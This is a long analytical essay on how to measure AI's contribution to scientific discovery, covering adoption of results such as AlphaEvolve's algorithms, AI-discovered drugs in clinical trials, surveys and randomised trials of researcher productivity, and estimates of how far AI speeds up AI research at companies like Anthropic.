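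The history of the physics prize gives his argument some independent support. Of the 33 discoveries of new things or properties that Schindler examined, 19 were surprises. An optimiser works towards a goal that someone has already defined, and a plate reader set to measure green light records nothing else. If something unexpected happened in one of Ginkgo's wells, it would probably have appeared in the data as a low yield.

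## Are results found by AI being used?

A cheaper recipe for making protein has little value until other laboratories use it, so adoption measures what funders and governments want from research more closely than a count of experiments or solved problems does.

Using an AI tool is different from using the results it finds. AlphaEvolve, for example, is a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves algorithms. Google offered it to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026. The number of customers would show how many use the tool, but not whether anyone uses the algorithms it finds, since a customer could run AlphaEvolve for months and get nothing worth keeping.

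### The stages of adoption

A result can pass through five stages, and each leaves something to count:

| Stage | What to count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Papers, press releases, database entries | The finder chooses what to announce |
| Checked by others | Replications, computer checks, completed trials | Failed checks often go unpublished |
| Built on | Later work that depends on the result | A citation may be a courtesy or a criticism |
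| Deployed | Products, approvals, systems that run it | Companies often keep this private |
| Shown to bring benefit | Money saved, patients cured, errors avoided | Someone must estimate what would have happened without it |

Most results never reach the last stage. If half of them survived each of the four steps after the announcement, one in 16 would bring a proven benefit. The survival rates can also change. If AI makes it ten times easier to announce a result but no easier to check one, announcements could grow tenfold while the number of useful results barely increases.

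The stages don't always come in this order. A company can deploy a result for years before announcing it, and doctors use some treatments whose benefits nobody has properly measured. "Use" also means different things in different fields. For example, using the discovery of a software flaw could mean repairing the flaw or exploiting it in an attack.

### Algorithms in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve has the best-documented record of deployment in computing. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each new version, and the system makes further changes to the most promising versions. It therefore works only on problems where a computer can score the answer.

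Google's Borg software schedules computing jobs across its machines. Each job needs both processing power and memory, so when a machine runs out of one, whatever remains of the other is wasted. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for placing jobs that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The rule is code that engineers can read, which made it easier to debug and deploy.

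AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, in the training of Google's Gemini models. The kernel became 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. The kernel had therefore taken up about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many more uses, including some outside Google:

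| Result | Where it stood | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rule | In production by May 2024 | 0.7% of computing resources |
| Gemini kernel | In use by May 2025 | 23% faster, and training 1% shorter |
| Circuit for multiplying matrices | In the design of a future Google chip, May 2025 | Not stated |
| Rule for reorganising data in Spanner, a Google database | Improvement reported in May 2026 | 20% less extra writing to storage |
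| Correction of DNA-reading errors | Helping scientists at PacBio, a maker of sequencing machines | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants |
| Routes for FM Logistic | Improvement reported in May 2026 | 10.4% better, saving over 15,000 km a year |
| Power flow in electricity grids | A trained model, with no deployment reported | Workable solutions found in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |

Not all of these results have been deployed. The grid result is an impressive improvement in a model, but no electricity company appears to run its network on it yet. Some deployments may be small. If FM Logistic's two figures refer to the same routes, the total distance was about 144,000 km a year, roughly what one or two long-haul lorries cover.

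Nearly all the evidence comes from Google, which found the algorithms, uses many of them and sells the tool. Even the favourable comments from PacBio appear in Google's announcement. Google has little reason to run a scheduling rule that makes its data centres worse, so the deployment is probably real. The size of the benefit is less certain, because outsiders can't measure it.

It is also unclear how much of the gain required AI. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve optimises a kernel in days, a task that took experts weeks, and that it found better rules for managing a cache (a store of frequently used data) in two days, where people had needed months. If engineers would eventually have found equally good rules, AI contributed only the savings made before they would have found them.

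Muon, a method for adjusting a neural network during training, is an example of a discovery made by people that has been widely adopted. It came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and cut the record by 21% in October 2024, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that several other organisations have since used Muon to train models thousands of times larger, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and that it is now part of PyTorch, a standard software package for machine learning. By contrast, two of the AI contributions to the same contest saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, by replacing slow code with faster library calls and by merging two operations.

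Cunningham and Shetty compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly but reach only the lower branches. On this view, agents can improve on the best human solution, but they soon stop making gains until a better model or a new human idea arrives. How widely a result is adopted can help test this, because a shallow improvement usually helps one program, while a deep one spreads to programs its finder never saw. Wide adoption doesn't always mean greater value, though, since a shallow rule that saves 0.7% of Google's computing may be worth more money than a deep idea that a hundred small laboratories adopt.

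### Predicted crystals

In materials science, AI has made predictions far faster than anyone can use them. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, its system for predicting crystals, had found 2.2 million new structures. GNoME uses neural networks to estimate the energy of candidate crystals, checks the promising ones with slower physics calculations, and learns from the results. About 380,000 of the structures were stable by these calculations, meaning they shouldn't break down into other known compounds. DeepMind reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

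That is about one in 500 of the stable structures, and even those 736 are not really cases of adoption, because the laboratories made the crystals independently of GNoME's predictions. The matches are good evidence that GNoME can predict crystals that exist, since it identified them without having been given data on them, but they don't show that anyone found the predictions useful. A better count would include only crystals that people made because GNoME had predicted them. A-Lab came closer to this, since it chose its targets partly with DeepMind's stability data, but re-examination did not support its claims of new materials.

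In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were trivial variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements, such as promethium, that would rule out most practical uses. They also objected to calling the predictions "materials", since a compound becomes a material only when it has some function.

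Despite their criticism, Cheetham and Seshadri thought the method could produce credible compositions and expected the list to contain some striking compounds. Lengthening the list would not easily address that criticism, because someone would still have to decide which entries deserve months of laboratory work. Biologists have found it much easier to use AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes, because they can look up a protein they already study.

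### Designed proteins

Protein design has a higher success rate, at least for the first laboratory test. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task for which researchers usually use specialised biology models. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so these results are not due to GPT-6.2 alone.

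An 11% success rate is useful. If it applied equally to every target, a laboratory that tested 20 designs would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. The rate probably varies between targets, so some would need many more designs.

Besides binding to its target, a protein intended as a drug must have the right effect once it binds, survive in the body and avoid harming the patient. OpenAI's designs have therefore passed an early check but haven't reached deployment, and counting them as adopted in late 2026 would be years too soon.

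### Drugs in clinical trials

In medicine, the stages of adoption are unusually well defined, because regulators require a series of trials before anyone can sell a drug. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the usual sizes and success rates published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | Main question | People | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | About 70% |
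| II | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | About 33% |
| III | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe in a larger group? | 300 to 3,000 | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the rates gives a 6% to 7% chance that a drug entering phase I will get through phase III.

As of October 2026, the FDA had fully approved no drug that AI discovered or designed. Three candidates are close enough to matter, and several others have failed or stalled:

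| Drug | Condition | AI's part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Machine learning and physical simulation helped to find the molecule | FDA decision due in March 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Lung fibrosis | Proposed both the target and the molecule | Phase III, with main results due around October 2029 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase III, with main results due from late 2028 |
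| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Identified the candidate | Failed to get beyond an early trial |
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Helped to design the molecule | Dropped after phase I |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Cerebral cavernous malformation, a disorder of blood vessels in the brain | Found a new use for a known compound | Limited effect in patients |

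Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, is furthest ahead. In two phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports another trial in which zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 36.5% of patients, compared with 13.9% for deucravacitinib, an approved drug that blocks the same protein, TYK2. The FDA has begun a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

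If the FDA approves zasocitinib, people will argue over whether it is the first approved AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020, combining machine learning with simulations of how molecules behave to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The drug's target was already known. Peter Tummino, who leads research at Nimbus, has said that he would not call it the first AI drug to win approval, although the label would be good publicity. Recording whether AI chose the target, designed the molecule or did both would be more informative than a single yes-or-no label.

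Rentosertib has the stronger claim, since AI proposed both its target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. *Redefining drug discovery* reports a phase IIa trial of 71 patients at 21 sites in China. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. This is promising because the disease normally reduces lung capacity. But the patients were divided among several doses and a placebo, so each group was small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in a phase III trial. About 320 patients at 47 centres will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year.

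### What the success rates mean

The most widely cited figures on AI-discovered drugs come from Jayatunga and colleagues, who searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies founded around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. According to the summary in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 drugs with phase I results succeeded (87.5%), but only four of the ten with phase II results did (40%).

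The phase I result, 21 successes in 24, is better than average, though how much better depends on the baseline. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives a historical success rate of 40% to 65%. If the true rate were 65%, a result at least this good would occur about 1% of the time. If it were 70%, the FDA's figure, the chance would be about 4%. The phase II result is much less certain, because four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. AI-discovered drugs could therefore be considerably better or worse than others at this stage.

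*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible reason for the difference between phases. Phase I mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase II tests whether acting on the drug's target helps patients. AI may be good at designing safe, well-absorbed molecules without being any better at choosing targets. Zasocitinib fits this account because it appears to be a better molecule for a target that researchers already understood.

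Bender and colleagues suggest that the phase I advantage may have little to do with AI, an objection that *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also reports. Most AI companies have worked on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair comparison would match each AI-discovered drug with an ordinary drug for a similar target. Until someone does this, the 87.5% reflects both the projects AI companies choose and the quality of their methods.

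The data have other weaknesses. The 75 drugs include vaccines, old drugs with new uses, and drugs for which AI found only the target. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that much of the information came from the companies, which can delay or omit bad news. Failures also don't always mean that the science was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies also drop drugs because of competition or a change of strategy, and *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia stopped one programme after disappointing data from a competitor's drug.

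Counting approvals is a slow way to find out whether AI helps drugs succeed. If all 75 drugs finish their trials, about seven would succeed at the observed rates for phases I and II and the usual rate for phase III, compared with about five at the FDA's ordinary rates. Chance could easily produce a difference of two, so even the final count might not settle the question. Success rates in each phase, from several hundred drugs, would be more informative and available years earlier.

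The lack of approvals so far also isn't strong evidence against AI, because most AI-discovered drugs haven't had time to be approved. In 2023, 67 of the 75 drugs were still in trials, mostly in phases I and II.

Prescriptions are a better measure of a drug's adoption than approvals, because an approved drug may not be widely used. Deucravacitinib went on sale for psoriasis in 2022, and its maker expected annual sales of more than $1 billion, but sales in 2025 were $291 million. Some analysts predict that zasocitinib could eventually earn $5 billion a year if regulators also approve it for other diseases, but its sales will also depend on whether doctors, patients and insurers accept it.

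### The contrast with hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters have adopted AI much faster. Stanford HAI notes that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now runs AI models in its regular service. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. On average, Google DeepMind's model forecasts hurricanes three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead.

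Weather forecasts can be checked soon after they are made, which is an advantage over drug development. For a storm's path, the error is the distance between its predicted and actual positions. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared forecasts for the season up to 6 September. DeepMind's model beat the Center's official forecasts of storm paths by up to 30% at five days, and was about as good at predicting storm strength.

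Each forecast could be checked within five days, and the comparison didn't depend on DeepMind's own account. The Center could also run the new model beside the old ones without relying on it, whereas a patient in a drug trial must take the drug. Forecasts accumulate quickly, with a new one every six hours while a storm lasts. But they are not fully independent, because a model that gets a storm wrong on Monday may well get the same storm wrong on Tuesday.

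Hurricane forecasters, however, have adopted an AI system, not a discovery made by AI. Each forecast is useful for only a few days, and the Center's staff still issue the official one. This is a good example of AI assisting experts, but it adds little to a count of AI discoveries in use. It is more valuable as an example of how to measure AI's performance. If drug companies had to publish predictions before each trial and an independent body scored them, outsiders could learn much sooner whether AI was getting better at choosing drugs.

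### How long adoption takes

The delay between a discovery and its use varies enormously between fields:

| Field | Result | Delay | What takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre software | AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | In use over a year before the public knew | Testing on the company's own machines |
| Machine learning | Muon (found by people) | Less than 18 months to wide use | Trying the method on large models |
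| Medicine | Zasocitinib | About 7 years from identification to the FDA's decision | Clinical trials and review |
| Medicine | Rentosertib | About 10 years from the start of the project to approval, if all goes well | Clinical trials and review |

Adoption can be even quicker when the right response is to stop using something. The designers of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, withdrew it a day after Anthropic published an attack that AI had found. For materials, the delay can't be measured from GNoME's 736 matches, because they don't show whether or when a prediction led someone to make a crystal.

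Older estimates suggest that long delays are normal in medicine. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed studies of how long research takes to reach patients. Several found an average of 17 years, but they measured between different start and end points, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, gives a drug development time of up to 15 years. For cancer drugs, phases I to III alone take an average of 10.8 years.

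Zasocitinib's seven years seem short compared with those figures, but AI is probably not the main reason. Doctors can see whether psoriasis has cleared after 16 weeks, while cancer researchers may have to follow patients for years to find out whether they live longer.

Rentosertib gives a clearer idea of how much time AI can save. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, the work from choosing the target to refining the molecule took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years. Phase I began in 2021, and a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III, which would mean 2029 or 2030. If we assume approval in 2030 and ignore any gap before phase I, the whole process would take about ten and a half years, compared with about thirteen and a half with a conventional start. AI made the early work three times faster but would make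 the whole process only about 1.3 times faster, another case of Amdahl's law.

Long delays also make adoption a measure of old technology. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in 2027, the approval will be evidence about the methods Nimbus used in 2020, before today's language models existed. A drug designed with the best models of 2026 may not reach the same point until the mid-2030s. Drug approvals are therefore a poor measure of current AI, as are Nobel Prizes, which take even longer.

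### Strengths and blind spots

Adoption is harder to fake than an announcement when the user is independent and would suffer if the result were wrong. Takeda had to test zasocitinib on nearly 3,000 patients before the FDA would consider it. A company that uses its own result faces no such test, and can describe an algorithm as "in production" whether it runs on ten machines or a million. Reports from outside users should therefore count for more than reports from the finder, and measurements by someone with no stake in the result should count the most.

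The indicator is close to what people value, but it favours results that make or save money. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 may be among the greatest discoveries that AI has contributed to, but it has no obvious commercial use. In mathematics, the nearest equivalent to deployment is other people building on a result, as they did with OpenAI's counterexample to the 1946 Erdős conjecture. A count of only products and approvals would include a slightly better delivery route but omit both of these results.

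Unreported failures are as much of a problem for measuring adoption as for counting solved problems. In 2025 Google DeepMind disclosed that it had tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. There is no such success rate for the data centres, so nobody outside Google knows whether the scheduling rule was one success among a few attempts or among hundreds.

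Secrecy may hide even more adoption. Google announced the scheduling rule after more than a year in production, so a public count of adopted results would have missed it during that time. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process that made the company's models generate text over 15% more efficiently. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR's review of discovery rates, calls it plausible that AI companies find many such improvements and don't disclose them. It also notes that Anthropic has limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 can help with developing frontier models, so outsiders can't easily find out what the company's own researchers can do with it. Adoption may therefore be both fastest and hardest to see in companies that can use a new algorithm the same day and have a strong reason to keep it from competitors.

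## What can paper counts, surveys and company records show?

Paper counts, surveys and company records are much quicker to collect than evidence of adoption. But they mostly measure activity, such as writing papers or merging code, and it is hard to tell how much knowledge that activity produces.

### A surge of mathematics papers

Mathematicians post most of their new work on arXiv, an online repository, before journals review it. METR counted 377 submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, in January 2026, close to the 2025 monthly average of 368. In July it counted 743. If papers arrive independently, a monthly count of this size typically varies by about 19 by chance, so chance can't explain July's excess of 375 over the 2025 average.

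By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Many of the mathematicians who disclosed AI's help would have written a paper anyway, so this share does not show how many additional papers AI produced. A "contribution" can be anything from a useful reference to the whole proof. The share also depends on what authors think they ought to disclose, which can change even if their use of AI does not.

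METR warns against treating the number of submissions as a measure of discoveries. A single company could distort the count, since OpenAI's October release contained almost as many documents as all the combinatorics submissions in July.

The average paper may also be changing. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of AI writing in papers from three repositories. Researchers who seemed to have adopted language models posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over 50% more on repositories for biology and the social sciences. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of journal publication in papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance in papers with them. Polished writing used to be a rough sign of careful work because it took effort, but language models have made it easy to produce.

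Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI methods published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. AI may not have caused all of these differences, since ambitious and well-funded scientists probably adopt new tools sooner. The range of topics studied shrank by 4.6% with AI adoption. One likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists towards the same questions. Most of these papers predate today's language models, so the pattern may have changed since.

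Paper counts are an early sign that researchers' habits have changed, but a poor measure of the effect on knowledge. If submissions double and the number of important papers stays the same, readers have twice as much to sort through with no gain in knowledge.

### What scientists report

Surveys can cover parts of research that never appear in a paper. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day. On average they reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Someone who now does a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours is working about 1.2 times as fast.

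About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory forms ten hypotheses a year and tests eight, so that its backlog grows by two. If AI increases hypotheses by half and tests by 10%, the laboratory will form 15, test about nine and add about six to the backlog. A growing backlog is therefore a sign that AI has sped up the early steps of research more than the testing. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise reports that AI helps less in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery. However, some of the waiting hypotheses may be poor ones that nobody would have written down before AI made them easy to produce.

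Usage logs do not rely on people's memory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists often asked AI what to investigate when they were exploring new directions. Once they were developing a specific question, they usually brought their own idea and asked AI to refine or evaluate it, which is closer to augmentation than to automation.

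Scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. When they didn't follow up, they may have been satisfied, but they may also have been checking the answer elsewhere or have given up.

The logs also cover only people who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions, but only sessions with Anthropic's own product. Each company's logs would therefore understate the AI use of a scientist who uses both companies' models.

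Liao and colleagues also report that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that 250 people answered and were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their answers are forecasts, so they do not show whether discovery has sped up so far.

### What a randomised trial adds

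People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls that programmers in METR's early-2025 trial took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR could detect this error because it had randomly chosen the tasks for which programmers could use AI. If the programmers had chosen, they might have used AI for the easy tasks, which would have gone quickly anyway. With random assignment, the tasks that allow AI are on average as hard as those that don't, so any difference in completion time is due either to AI or to chance. A statistical test can estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

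No such check exists for most surveys. METR (2026) asked engineers and researchers how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the trial in mind. If everyone overestimated by as much as the programmers in the trial, a factor of about 1.4, the true multiple for March 2026 would be about 1.4 instead of 2. Nobody knows whether that correction still applies to people who have had another year of practice.

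Repeating the trial has become harder because people lose more by working without AI. METR (2026) instead analyzed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time its staff had actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x. This method covers only work that people chose to give to AI. They would otherwise have skipped some of those tasks, and the estimated savings on such tasks don't free time for other work. A trial comparing the newest model with last year's might be easier to run, because no one would have to give up AI altogether.

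### More code and a few more releases

Even a correct measure of time saved on single tasks would not show how much more work people finish. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages describe the same programmers, each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and judge when it is ready.

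*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share the company later reversed did not rise. This suggests the extra code wasn't full of obvious mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the code was useful, because the company had made the number of pull requests a target, and harmless changes that nobody needed wouldn't be reversed either.

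### The paper that MIT disavowed

Late in 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which prominent economists praised. The paper described a large company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that product innovation rose by 17%.

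In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper.

The paper appeared to combine random assignment with measured output and to follow discoveries all the way to products, which other studies had not done. But it did not name the company, and outsiders could not examine the data, so readers could judge the design and the statistics but not whether the experiment had taken place. Internal figures from AI companies call for the same caution because outsiders cannot check them either, though there is no sign that anyone invented them.

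### Fourteen metrics for AI companies

AI companies hold the most detailed records of automation in AI research itself. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking it, some of which concern safety and human oversight. These six bear most directly on how much of the work AI does:

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Timing | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | AI does the tasks well | Leads | Test answers in the training data |
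| Researchers' time | Less coding, more directing and reviewing of AI | Lags | New company priorities |
| Headcount | Fewer researchers | Lags | Funding or the job market |
| Use of computing power | A larger share runs the company's own agents | Lags | More efficient models, or a change in customer demand |
| Capital share of spending | Computing grows relative to salaries | Lags | Bigger training runs or dearer chips |
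| Permission lists | Agents may take major actions without approval | May lead slightly | Rules that staff ignore in practice |

Chan and colleagues class the task scores as leading indicators and many of the other metrics as lagging indicators. Permission lists may be an exception, since a company can allow an action before any agent takes it.

Headcount can even rise as automation advances. While people still do the work that limits overall progress, better AI makes each of them more valuable, so a company may hire more of them. Headcount might fall only when automation is nearly complete.

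The capital share is hard to interpret because it can rise without any increase in automation. A company that spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on salaries and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles the computing budget to train one very large model, the share rises to 86%, although the same people are doing the same work. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If the share of computing that runs internal agents also rises, especially relative to the share that serves customers, automation becomes a more likely explanation.

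A combination of metrics could still mislead. Suppose AI does everything except choose the direction of research, which is 5% of the work. The metrics would show almost complete automation, but progress would still be limited by how quickly people could choose directions. Automating the last 5% would barely change the metrics but could greatly speed up progress.

Companies might also report selectively. Chan and colleagues worry that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, while Toner and colleagues note that companies could choose figures that attract investors. These motives would bias the figures in opposite directions, so outsiders can't correct for the bias without knowing which motive is stronger. Independent evaluators could check some of the figures, and governments could collect the most sensitive ones confidentially and publish industry-wide totals.

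### Eight times as much code

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed company figures so far. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of its merged code, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. According to Kwa, output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

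Anthropic writes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa tries to estimate the actual gain as researcher uplift, where an uplift of two means that AI is as useful as making every researcher twice as fast at everything. The argument is Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function:

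*Y* = *C*^β · *O*^(1−β)

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code increases by a factor of *M* and other work stays the same, the uplift is *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

That is more than Amdahl's law allows. If coding is half the work, even instant coding can only double the overall speed. Amdahl's law assumes that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, but in Kwa's formula extra code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

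Kwa defends this assumption by pointing to the eightfold increase. If code and other work were needed in fixed proportions, researchers who could produce code instantly and without effort would spend all their time on the other half of the job. They would do twice as much of it and need only twice as much code, so they would have no reason to merge eight times as much.

A more general formula lets Kwa vary how easily code can replace other work:

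| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity) | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not easily (0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with how good a substitute code is, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much. A smaller speedup is enough when code is a good substitute, because they then spend most of the day on it. The offset is partly luck, since it works best when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to eight.

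The result depends far more on β. The uplift exceeds two only if coding used to take up more than a third of researchers' time, because the cube root of eight is two. Kwa's value of one half is roughly the median of the values people called reasonable when asked, and Kwa accepts that a fuller analysis should vary it.

The figures from Demirer, Musolff and Yang allow a rough check. If 2.8 times as much coding activity led to 1.3 times as many releases, the same formula gives a β of about 0.25. With that β, eight times as much code would give an uplift of only about 1.7. Releases are a crude measure of output, and most programmers do not do AI research. Still, a β of one half would imply a 67% rise in releases, more than double the 30% the economists found.

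Kwa's calculation also treats a line of code written in 2026 as worth as much as an older one. Ten programmers in METR's trial worked on tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4. Kwa then allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

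Some of the new code may have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagree, thinks the increase in useful code could be closer to 2.5 times, which would put the uplift at about 1.6 in the simple formula. The original estimate of 2.8 could also be too low, because Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made other work 1.3 times more productive, the estimate would rise to 3.2.

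Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. An uplift above two is plausible, but the published figures are not enough to establish it, because the uplift depends on how researchers divide their time and how useful the new code is, both of which Anthropic could measure.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what the number means. Taken literally, the figure implies that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast.

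Progress also depends on computing power, so it speeds up by less than the researchers do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that, if computing power stays the same, the pace of AI research grows roughly as researcher uplift to the power of 0.55. By that rule, a fourfold uplift would make research 2.1 times as fast, but Anthropic stated in April that the acceleration was "well short" of a doubling. Kwa's first estimate of 2.8 gives a factor of about 1.8, which could fit that statement, but only barely.

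Anthropic has also tried to measure models' research judgement. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models to suggest the next step without seeing what happened afterwards. A Claude model that could see the outcome rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the Claude model rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Testing models only on moments when researchers went wrong would therefore greatly overstate the models' judgement.

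### Would more data settle the dispute?

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data alone would settle how far the automation of AI research will go. Their report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants expected rapid progress towards systems far more capable than people, and others expected slower progress that would level off. Either group could explain away evidence against its view as temporary.

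AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software and predict that the problem would soon disappear. When AI took over more research tasks, those who expected fast progress saw the start of an acceleration. Those who expected slow progress replied that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so progress would stop when they ran out.

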